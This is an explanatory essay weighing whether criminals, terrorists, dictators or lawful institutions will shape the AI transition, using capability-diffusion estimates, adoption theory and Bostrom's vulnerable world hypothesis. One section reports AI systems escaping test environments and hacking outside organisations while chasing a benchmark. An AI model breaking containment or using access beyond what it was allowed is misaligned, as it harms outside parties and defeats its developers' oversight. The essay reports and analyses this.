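# Will hostile actors or mainstream institutions decide how the singularity unfolds?

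## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence far surpasses human ability and change becomes too fast for people to predict or steer by ordinary means. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann talked with his colleague Stanislaw Ulam about accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that most later writers have had in mind. A machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it would design a better one, which would design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew on von Neumann and Good and wrote that he would be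 surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

In 2026 several people who run AI companies announced that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Shivam, *AI singularity explained*). Elon Musk agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund to expect rapid change; Clark used the phrase "the early stages of the singularity" in *Import AI 477* (2026). When a reporter asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell whether the moment had arrived, he answered "No, and nor does Altman", because Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. Much of the disagreement is about the word "singularity". TechCentral's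 *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* points out that the parties have no shared definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but adds that present systems cannot keep learning on the job as a new employee does (quoted in The Week, *Have we reached the AI singularity?*).

On the strict definition, the singularity has probably not started, but the transition period may have. This is the time between AI that matches skilled people at much of their work and AI that far exceeds them. The argument over hostile actors and mainstream institutions is about those years. If Vinge is right, our models of the world will no longer apply afterward, and it will make little sense to ask whose plan is winning.

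*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the transition by comparing the growth of human and AI research. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The amount of research that AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them rises about 2.5-fold and each unit of that power yields about ten times as much work as it did a year before. This growth is hardly noticeable while AI does only a small share of the world's research. But if machines contribute as much as all human researchers in one year, one unit each, then a year later people contribute 1.04 units and machines 25, and the total has risen from 2 to about 26. MacAskill and his co-author conclude that a century of technological progress could arrive in under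 ten years.

That is a projection from the trends of early 2025, and it holds only if those trends last until the two kinds of research effort are equal. The paper also concedes that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. Its more useful point for the present question is that people do not speed up at all. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Legislatures and courts would still work at their usual speed while the technology advanced faster. This could favour attackers, who don't need institutional approval, but it could equally favour whoever owns the data centres where the extra research takes place. The paper lists both dangers: new weapons of mass destruction, and a takeover by the people who control superintelligence.

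### The actors and the tools

A hostile actor here means a criminal, a terrorist group or an authoritarian ruler who uses AI to harm or dominate others. The three have little else in common, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A criminal usually wants money, and so has an interest in banks, shops and victims surviving. A terrorist group may want attention, revenge or the collapse of a political order, and some would accept destruction too great for any thief to profit from. An authoritarian ruler wants to stay in power and already has a police force to help.

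A mainstream institution is a lawful company, government, university or international body that acts openly and answers to some outside check, such as a court, an electorate, a regulator or a free press. Institutions that behave badly, such as reckless companies, can still meet this definition.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at any given time. Developers train them by running enormous numbers of calculations over text and other data. The computing power needed to train and run a model is usually called "compute". A developer that keeps a model on its own machines can watch for abuse and cut off abusers. It gives up that control if it makes the model open-weight, which means publishing the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the weights and run the model unsupervised, and the developer cannot recall it.

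Uplift, a term that matters for almost every later argument, is how much AI help improves a person's success at a task beyond what they could achieve with the other means they already have. If a would-be poisoner gets a correct answer from a chatbot but could have found it in a library, the uplift is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming.

### Where the claim comes from

The view that hostile actors will have the upper hand in the transition period has no standard text. People base it on two observations, that lawbreakers adopt new tools without waiting for permission and that destroying is easier than protecting. Different writers emphasize different observations. The security writer Bruce Schneier, for instance, contrasts quick actors with strong ones.

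The best-known precursor of the claim is *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear bomb required raw materials that private individuals could not get and information that governments guarded, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. The newer technologies, he thought, would require knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials, and because their products could copy themselves, a small release could grow into a large one. Joy called this danger knowledge-enabled mass destruction and foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". One such individual he had in mind was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs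 over 17 years. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

Joy's argument depends heavily on his claim that knowledge *alone* would suffice. If laboratory skill, equipment, money and accomplices matter as well, a machine that provides knowledge removes one obstacle among several, and the size of that obstacle has to be measured. Joy gave a reason to fear that extreme individuals will destroy things, but not to expect that they will build the strongest AI or govern anything afterwards. Bostrom later generalized the fear about destruction in his vulnerable world hypothesis.

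Marc Goodman, a former police officer who writes about crime and technology, broadened the idea in 2013, arguing that technology keeps raising the number of people one person can affect. His version covers theft as well as killing, which makes it easier to believe but less dramatic. It also applies to people who design vaccines or patch widely used software, so it doesn't by itself show which side gains more.

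Tim Urban's version of the claim is about building superintelligent AI rather than destroying things. In a two-part 2015 essay on his blog Wait But Why, he imagined a malicious person, group or government developing the first superintelligent AI and using it for evil plans. He called this the Jafar Scenario, after the villain who gets hold of the genie in *Aladdin*. This is the strongest form of the claim, because the hostile actor builds the AI first and controls the outcome.

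Urban did not think the experts he had been reading believed that hostile actors would decide the outcome. He reported that most of them worried about creators who rush to be first, think too little about safety, and lose control of what they have made. By this reasoning, bad people would have as much trouble containing a superintelligence as good people, so their intentions would soon stop mattering. Urban cites surveys of experts on when such AI might arrive, but none on this point, so it should be treated as one careful reader's impression from 2015.

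The reasoning also depends on nobody being able to control a superintelligent machine. If somebody finds a way to control one, and a malicious engineer can use it as well as a well-meaning one, then the creator's motives matter enormously. People who are optimistic about solving the control problem therefore have more reason to fear Jafar than pessimists do.

### The suspicion that we like villains too much

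The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason in 2008 why stories of this kind attract so much attention. His blog post "The Bad Guy Bias", which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, consists mostly of a quotation from a newspaper column that Shankar Vedantam wrote after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai. Vedantam argued that nations spend far more effort on tragedies caused by people acting deliberately than on those that cause the most suffering, and that people think of the victims of killers but forget the victims of car accidents and smoking. Hanson added one sentence, saying he expected the same bias to distort thinking about the future and make people worry more about "evil alien intent" than about unintentional catastrophe.

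The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to terrorists in a comment under the post. He wrote that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when they could have been trying to understand how well-intentioned projects "go wrong by default". In the same debate he remarked that good intentions are common and easy to come by, and he thought the hard part was technical.

There is some laboratory evidence for the bias. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes work by the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, who had 80 people read a short story about a harmful act. It reports that attention to whether somebody meant harm can distort people's understanding of how much damage there was. Hanson's extension of this to forecasts is plausible, but the finding itself is about judgement after the event.

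An interest in villains is not always a mistake. In MinibearRex's 2012 rerun of *The Bad Guy Bias* on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter, Eugine_Nier, observed that a firm commitment to revenge can deter a person but not nature. Another commenter, Desrtopa, replied that villains also adapt. Criminals who are denied weapons look for other suppliers, so a given effort may improve safety less than it would against an earthquake. I think both points apply to AI safeguards. Punishment might deter a fraudster but would not fix a faulty training method, and a fraudster, unlike an earthquake, will probe the safeguard for holes. These points help show where effort should go, but they don't settle whether the claim is true. If people are too fond of an idea, that is a reason to check it carefully, but it may still be true.

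### Decisive in what sense?

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "decide". An actor can be decisive by building the strongest AI first, as the United States was first to build the atomic bomb, or by doing the most harm. But fraud gangs that use AI to imitate the voices of their victims' relatives might together take more from the public than any other abusers of AI without delaying the release of the next frontier model.

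A hostile actor could also cause irreversible harm alone, without leading any race or having an army. Joy recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist loses his family to violence, goes mad and spreads a disease he has made himself. Hostile actors could also set the course indirectly, by provoking a response. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 controlled no state, but the governments that responded to them went to war and rebuilt airport security across the world.

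Suppose a terrorist group downloads an open-weight model, gets substantial help from it in making a pathogen, and kills 5,000 people. Legislatures then outlaw open-weight models and put the leading laboratories under military guard. In this scenario, "Hostile actors will decide how the singularity unfolds" is false in the first three senses, because the group has not built the strongest AI, has probably not done the most harm if AI-assisted fraud or war took a greater toll that year, and has left a world that recovers. The claim is true in the last sense, because the group has changed how superintelligence is developed more than most AI companies ever will.

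Even there it is only partly true, because the group forced governments to act but didn't choose their response. Other governments might have spent the money on vaccines and air filters and left the laboratories alone. Anyone who relies on this sense therefore has to credit institutions with part of the result, and how institutions have behaved under pressure is also evidence about hostile actors.

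### The trouble with dictators

Urban's examples of malicious builders were ISIS, Iran and North Korea. ISIS was then an armed movement holding seized territory, while Iran and North Korea are states with ministries, universities and national budgets. Counting states as hostile actors makes it much easier to imagine a hostile actor building a powerful AI, because states have considerable money and organisation.

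How we classify actors can change the answer even when the facts stay the same. If an authoritarian state trained the world's strongest model and used it to watch its citizens, someone who counts dictators as hostile actors would say that hostile actors won. Someone who counts every government as an institution would say that money, compute and organisation decided the outcome, as they usually do.

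According to a published abstract, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats misuse by small actors, chiefly with biological and cyber weapons, separately from misuse by large actors, which could end in global totalitarianism. Gizmodo quotes his names for the two dangers, "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power". The heading over the part on destruction echoes Joy's phrase from 2000 about a terrible empowerment, as madplay notes in a summary, *Dario Amodei's 《The Adolescence of Technology》*. The separation makes practical sense. Amodei wants export controls on critical hardware as a defence against totalitarian use of AI. Such controls may hurt a state that needs many thousands of chips, but they would do little about a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a rented machine.

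It makes sense to count authoritarian rulers as hostile actors, because of what they use AI for, but never to add their resources to those of criminals and terrorists. Some cases are still hard to classify. Outside checks on power come in degrees, and an elected government can remove them one at a time. A commercial laboratory under an authoritarian government may behave like any other company until the ruler wants something from it. Anyone who concludes that hostile actors will prevail should therefore state whether the conclusion still holds when authoritarian rulers are excluded.

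### Perhaps neither

AI systems themselves, rather than hostile actors or mainstream institutions, may decide how the singularity unfolds. Some people interpret an incident in July 2026 that way. An OpenAI system under test got out of its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. The intrusion ran over a weekend, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI recognised its own system only days later. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) said the technology had hacked another company "on its own". At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also left a test environment and hacked several outside organisations.

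No criminal, terrorist or dictator took part in either case. But the OpenAI system was pursuing a benchmark that people had set for it, as TechCentral points out, and it neither chose its own goal nor built a successor. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge whom Live Science quotes in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, blamed the OpenAI affair on incompetence, because nobody had properly sealed the test environment. His reading closely matches the careless builder that Urban's experts describe. How far such behaviour should be attributed to the AI rather than the institution will depend on how much of it a competent developer could have prevented.

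Competitive pressure is the other candidate. Vinge argued that advances offer such great economic and military advantages that outlawing them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". On this view, companies and governments own the machines but have little choice about how things unfold, because any that holds back loses its place to a rival. Joy's essay quotes two darker versions of this idea, neither of which depends on a hostile actor. In one, the roboticist Hans Moravec describes robot industries bidding up the price of matter and energy until humans can no longer afford to live. In the other, Kaczynski describes people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide.

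The idea can be partly tested. If pressure decides the outcome, replacing the head of one AI company with a more cautious person should change little, and people inside the industry who want to slow down should look for help outside it. According to Shivam, something like the second prediction happened in July 2026, when more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing frontier development in case that became necessary. This doesn't prove the idea, because employees may ask for outside rules for other reasons. And if a government did slow the race, that would show that institutions can still choose.

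Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, each with different strengths. Theory can establish the conditions under which a small attacker beats a large defender, but whether those conditions hold has to be measured. History shows how criminals, armies and companies have adopted new tools, though none of those tools improved itself. Experiments that compare people with and without AI help come closest to isolating uplift, but researchers have to use harmless stand-ins for the worst tasks, and the results become outdated as models improve. A case report can establish that a criminal or terrorist group did a certain thing with AI, but not how often this happens, because the most careful offenders stay hidden and a company sees only its own users. Counts of chips, money and staff are the best guide to who could build the strongest AI, but they are of little use for judging who could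 do terrible damage with someone else's. Forecasts record what informed people expected, and those people may be as drawn to stories about villains as everyone else.

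## Theory of how new capabilities spread

Outsiders often take up a new technology before large organisations do. In *The Quick vs. the Strong* (2017), Bruce Schneier calls these outsiders "the quick" and argues that powerful institutions, "the strong", are slower to use a new technology but use it more effectively. He lists hackers, dissidents, marginalised groups and criminals among those who gained early from the internet, because it let them publish and organise in ways that had been too hard before. Governments and big companies took longer to work out what to do with it, but it then did more for them because they had more power to begin with.

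In 2017 he judged that "right now, trends favor the strong". A few companies, such as Facebook and Google, controlled much of what people did online, and governments in Russia and China, but also in the United States and Britain, were extending their legal control over the internet. He didn't expect this to last. If history was any guide, the balance moved in cycles, and in another 20 years a newer technology could easily tip it back.

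Schneier was writing a short commentary on a novel and measured nothing, and his "quick" include people who organise protests as well as people who steal. Still, his claim that hostile actors should do best early, before institutions have caught up, can be applied to AI. One difference is that a criminal in the 1990s could use much the same internet as a ministry, whereas the most capable AI models first appear inside the few companies that can afford to train them, so the strong have them before the quick do. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay cited George Orwell's 1945 essay on the atomic bomb, which the reader summarised as saying that staggeringly expensive weapons belong to rich governments and cheap, simple ones favour the underdog. Both parts of that rule apply to AI, because the best model of the day is staggeringly expensive but an equally good one is cheap a few years later.

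### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what falling costs do for each side. Their model follows the money through two conversions. A developer invests i dollars. The chips on sale at the time turn those dollars into a number of calculations, f_h(i). The training algorithm, f_a, turns the calculations into performance p, for instance how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text. Put together:

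p = f_a(f_h(i))

A given AI capability becomes cheaper to train over time because chips and algorithms both improve. The number of calculations per dollar from machine-learning chips has roughly doubled every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a program to classify the ImageNet collection of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

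Better chips or algorithms increase the performance a developer gets for a given investment. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this. A fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and a fixed sum buys more performance (the performance effect). Because the same improvement causes both, cheaper training doesn't by itself let poorer developers catch up with richer ones. For example, an algorithm that lets a university train last year's best model also lets OpenAI train a better one.

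Pilz and colleagues illustrate how capabilities spread with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, who all want a capability X that appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At first nobody has it. The large investor gets it after one round of improvements, the company gets it after another, and eventually the individual does too. By then the large investor's models are well past that level. If X is dangerous, such as the ability to find and exploit holes in software, the order should be the same, so the richest developers should normally reach dangerous capabilities first.

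This counts heavily against a criminal or terrorist group building the strongest AI, as in Tim Urban's Jafar Scenario, but much less against an authoritarian ruler doing so. Pilz and colleagues point out that well-resourced actors such as authoritarian states could train models far closer to the frontier than any individual could.

The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers have the same chips and algorithms, and that none can use a model another developer trained. More realistic assumptions about spending and knowledge give the leaders a greater advantage. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. It published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4, so rivals had to rediscover its methods, hire its staff or wait for leaks.

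The assumption that fails badly is that people use only the models they train. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, people with no training budget got a model that had required a large one. Theft would also give people models they couldn't have trained, but without the developer's consent, and Pilz and colleagues count competitors, states and even major terrorist groups among the possible thieves.

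Performance ceilings also narrow the gap between leaders and followers. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader who spends more on that task gains next to nothing while everyone else catches up. General-purpose AI seems far from any such limit, but particular crimes may not be. A fraudster who imitates voices needs an imitation good enough to fool a frightened parent, and a better one brings in little extra money. The leader's more advanced model might still help defenders, and the leader can run many more copies of it, but that won't always be enough. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even with a very capable protein model, defenders might struggle to find cures for toxic agents designed with a slightly weaker one.

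Small, specialised models are another exception, because training one doesn't require a large investment. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did, and similar tools could play a part in biological weapons. The first company to have a dangerous capability may also not be the first to notice it. Without rigorous testing, a developer may learn what its model can do only after the public has it.

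### How long a small group has to wait

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a small group has $1 million. The group can match today's leading model once training such a model has become a thousand times cheaper. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of r every year, the wait in years is:

t = log(1000) / log(r)

If the compute needed falls 3-fold each year, the group waits about 6.3 years. A 6-fold yearly fall shortens the wait to about 3.9 years, and a 60-fold fall shortens it to about 1.7 years. All three rates come from research on how quickly developers have learned to do more with the same compute.

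The 3-fold rate goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. The 6-fold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related capability C to training compute F:

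C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of a developer's methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained the same way at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

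The estimate of k is the weak point. Only three model families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two families imply yearly gains of 4-fold and 5-fold and the third implies 20-fold, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range runs from 1-fold, which means no gain, to 50-fold. The small group would wait 1.8 years at 50-fold and forever at 1-fold.

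With k at 0.168, a thousandfold difference in compute amounts to about 1.16 points on their scale, slightly more than the distance between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. The group makes up those 1.16 points in 3.9 years. But the best models have been gaining 0.55 points a year, because the leaders' budgets grow as well as their skill. If that continued, the leader would by then be about 2.1 points ahead, a wider gap than at the start. The group would still be able to do everything that today's leading model can do, which may be all a terrorist wants.

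The 60-fold rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a dozen levels of test performance, the analysis traced how the smallest amount of compute that had achieved that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average fall was nearly 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold. The author expected a lower rate, about 20-fold, for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

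A critic commenting on the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that its method was unreliable because the results varied so widely. The estimates for individual levels of performance range from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The critic added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer "reasoning" models reduce training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. But the critic agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for a group that is catching up.

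Followers can move quickly partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that reviews estimates of software progress, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation needs a better model to copy, so a group that relies on it can catch up with leaders but can't overtake them. The essay's best guess for software progress is 10-fold a year, which it presents as a very rough estimate.

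| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait for the small group | Wait across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 6.3 years | – |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 3.9 years | 1.8 years to never |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.0 years | 1.8 to 10 years |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.3 years | 1.3 to 10 years |
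| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 years | – |

These waits assume that the price of compute stays constant. If better chips keep doubling compute per dollar every two years, the waits at 3-fold, 6-fold and 60-fold shorten to about 4.8, 3.2 and 1.6 years.

Other considerations make the wait longer. MIRI's method in particular tracks the world's most efficient developers, and a group with $1 million may have nobody as good. There is also evidence that better algorithms help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type of network it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiment, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. A small group would then get only part of the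 gains measured at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this bias towards large scale as established, and describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only for developers with enough compute to exploit them.

The question is still open. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found a related effect to be negligible in its data. Epoch AI also notes that the transformer experiments used very small models and that the conclusions about frontier training extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Three or four years seems a reasonable guess for how long a competent group would wait, but half or twice that would not be surprising.

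A small group doesn't have to wait for training costs to fall if somebody publishes a model's weights. If the leader publishes its weights on the day it finishes training, the group can use the model immediately and spend its $1 million on running it. If a competitor publishes an equally good model a year later, the group waits one year, even if training costs have hardly fallen. The leader's head start lasts only until a small group can train the model, somebody releases one like it, or somebody steals it, whichever happens first. For criminals and terrorists, a release or a theft will usually end the head start, since neither requires them to train anything.

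### Why some organisations adopt and others don't

A group that can afford a tool, or get it free, may still be unable to use it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain this problem in armies and armed groups. His *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) names two things that decide who adopts a military innovation. Financial intensity is the money it requires, and organisational capital is an organisation's ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Expensive innovations can favour rich and powerful countries, according to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, FPRI's summary of his book, whose cases include battleships, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. A cheap innovation that forces an organisation to remake itself may favour newcomers. In a 2010 interview with CNAS, a Washington think tank, Horowitz said the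 routines an organisation has built around an old technology can become "a virtual albatross" while nimbler actors move ahead.

Suicide bombing is his example of an innovation that costs little but greatly disrupts the group adopting it. An often-cited estimate puts the price of a bomb at $150. But the group has to find people who will kill themselves, persuade them to go through with it and train them differently, since they don't need to learn how to evade capture. It also has to accept losing members, some of them experienced. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, formed in 1982 and launched its first suicide attack that November, before it had any settled way of fighting. Three older and better-established groups, the Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque separatists of ETA, did not adopt the tactic in the short or medium term. Colombia's FARC guerrillas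 reportedly tried and failed. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent people to Hezbollah to learn the tactic before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

Horowitz also statistically analysed 233 groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. For religious groups in their first five years, the estimated probability of adopting suicide bombing was 50 to 60 per cent. It fell to 27 per cent by year 15 and 15 per cent by year 22. For non-religious groups it never exceeded 7.5 per cent, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz suggests that the know-how spread through religious networks, so groups outside them had fewer chances to learn it.

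This evidence has problems. Horowitz measured every group's age as of 2006, regardless of when it had decided whether to use suicide bombing. His percentages therefore compare old groups with young ones rather than following groups as they age, and the young groups formed when suicide bombing was already well known. In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the case after addressing what they saw as faults in the research design, and found that it "fails to support adoption capacity theory". They think the tactical need to get at enemies with superior technology better explains why groups turn to suicide attacks. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of history and international security, they also argued that a group's size would measure its flexibility better than its age does.

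So it is doubtful that youth itself makes groups adopt more readily. Horowitz's distinction between paying for a tool and reorganising around it is still useful, and it implies different rates of spread for different uses of AI. Writing fraudulent messages with a downloaded model takes little money and hardly any change in a fraudster's habits, so it should spread fast. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums and a highly skilled organisation, so only a handful of companies and states can do it. A terrorist group that wants to make a pathogen might get AI advice for almost nothing and still lack the organisation to run a secret laboratory. A hospital or water company may be able to afford AI that defends its network but have procedures that don't allow it to be used.

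Motive also affects who adopts a new capability. If Gilli and Gilli are right, an armed group that can't otherwise reach a stronger enemy has a reason to accept the disruption that adoption brings, while a comfortable institution has less reason to until someone attacks it.

### Using the head start

Dangerous AI capabilities usually appear first in a few leading models, so defenders can find out what attackers will soon be able to do. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time before those capabilities spread an "adaptation buffer". *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) is her response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from spreading by tracking chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that terrorists might use AI to cause a catastrophe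 but thinks that trying to deny them access indefinitely would fail.

Toner's reason is the access effect. A government can manage to watch the frontier because only a few developers can afford to work there, but stopping anyone from obtaining a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, means watching more people every year as the cost falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to search anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

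Toner would therefore use the buffer to make attacks less harmful. Governments could train the operators of power grids and other vital services to deal with hacking, and companies could use the best models to build defensive software before attackers have anything comparable. She suggests guarding against disease by screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks sooner, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work on many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as sketches. Most of them would be useful even if terrorists never used AI, which makes them easier to justify when the length of the buffer is so uncertain.

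Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a new capability, as many already do. According to Toner, open equivalents of private frontier models have tended to follow after months or years. Researchers can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts before a leading model has them. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make *known* pathogens, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of that kind.

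The buffer does not protect against a hostile actor who is already at the frontier. An authoritarian ruler with a leading laboratory doesn't have to wait for new capabilities to spread. In such cases Toner is more willing to restrict access and, like Amodei, sees a use for export controls on chips.

Toner also accepts that her strategy might fail. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or vital services could prove too hard to reform in time. Very fast progress worries her most. If AI took over enough of AI research to make training methods improve ten times as fast, a wait of 3.9 years would shrink to less than five months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives some reason to think small groups would benefit less than this suggests, because they would lack the compute to take advantage of the new methods.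 But a group that downloads or steals a finished model doesn't need compute for training.

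## Theory of when a small attacker can outweigh strong defenders

A defender with a thousand times an attacker's money can still lose, because it has to stop every attack. If that is generally true, it hardly matters that the richest developers get each new capability first.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in hacking and nine that defenders do. The first list includes "attackers only need one success" and the second includes "attackers must penetrate all defenses", and both are true. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, then an antivirus program, then software that looks for odd behaviour, and a mistake at any stage can end the attack, but the intruder can usually try again.

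Some simple arithmetic shows when each slogan wins. Suppose an attacker has to pass k barriers, with the same chance q at each. The chance of getting through all of them is

p = q^k

With five barriers and an even chance of getting past each, p is about 3 per cent, and 100 attempts will almost certainly produce a success. If the chance at each barrier is 10 per cent, p is 1 in 100,000, and 100 attempts have a 0.1 per cent chance of producing one.

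How much AI raises p depends on which barriers it lowers. If AI removes one of the five 10 per cent barriers, for example by supplying missing knowledge, p rises tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. If it doubles the attacker's chance at every barrier, p rises 32-fold. Bill Joy feared that knowledge would become the only barrier, in which case removing it would raise p to 1. Only experiments can show how much AI actually changes these numbers.

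### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

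Bostrom's main example is a world in which a nuclear bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such a bomb secret for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists not to publish, and somebody else would have had the same idea anyway. A government could close physics departments and confiscate window panes, but pieces of glass would still be everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. Even in his optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity or glass and face informers and police raids.

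Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly its present state. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have very varied motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

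Only one of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, Type-1 or "easy nukes", depends on small groups. In this type, a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. How easy it has to be depends on how much harm each use does. Bostrom thinks a small nuclear bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to make might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce something that killed billions, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

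In Type-2a, "safe first strike", powerful states have stronger reasons to cause destruction, though causing it gets no easier. If the Cold War superpowers had been unable to hide missiles in submarines, whichever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and each would have feared that the other would strike first. In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a great many ordinary people each do a little damage for a small private gain. Type-0, "surprising strangelets", is an accident caused by a danger nobody noticed, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

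In one of Bostrom's variations, the Manhattan Project's scientists calculate a 1 per cent chance that the first nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and they need ten more years to settle the question. They might go ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom classes this as Type-2a because rivalry would have caused the disaster. A company that releases a risky AI model because a competitor is about to release one is in a similar position. The vulnerable world hypothesis could therefore be true even if criminals and terrorists never decided the outcome.

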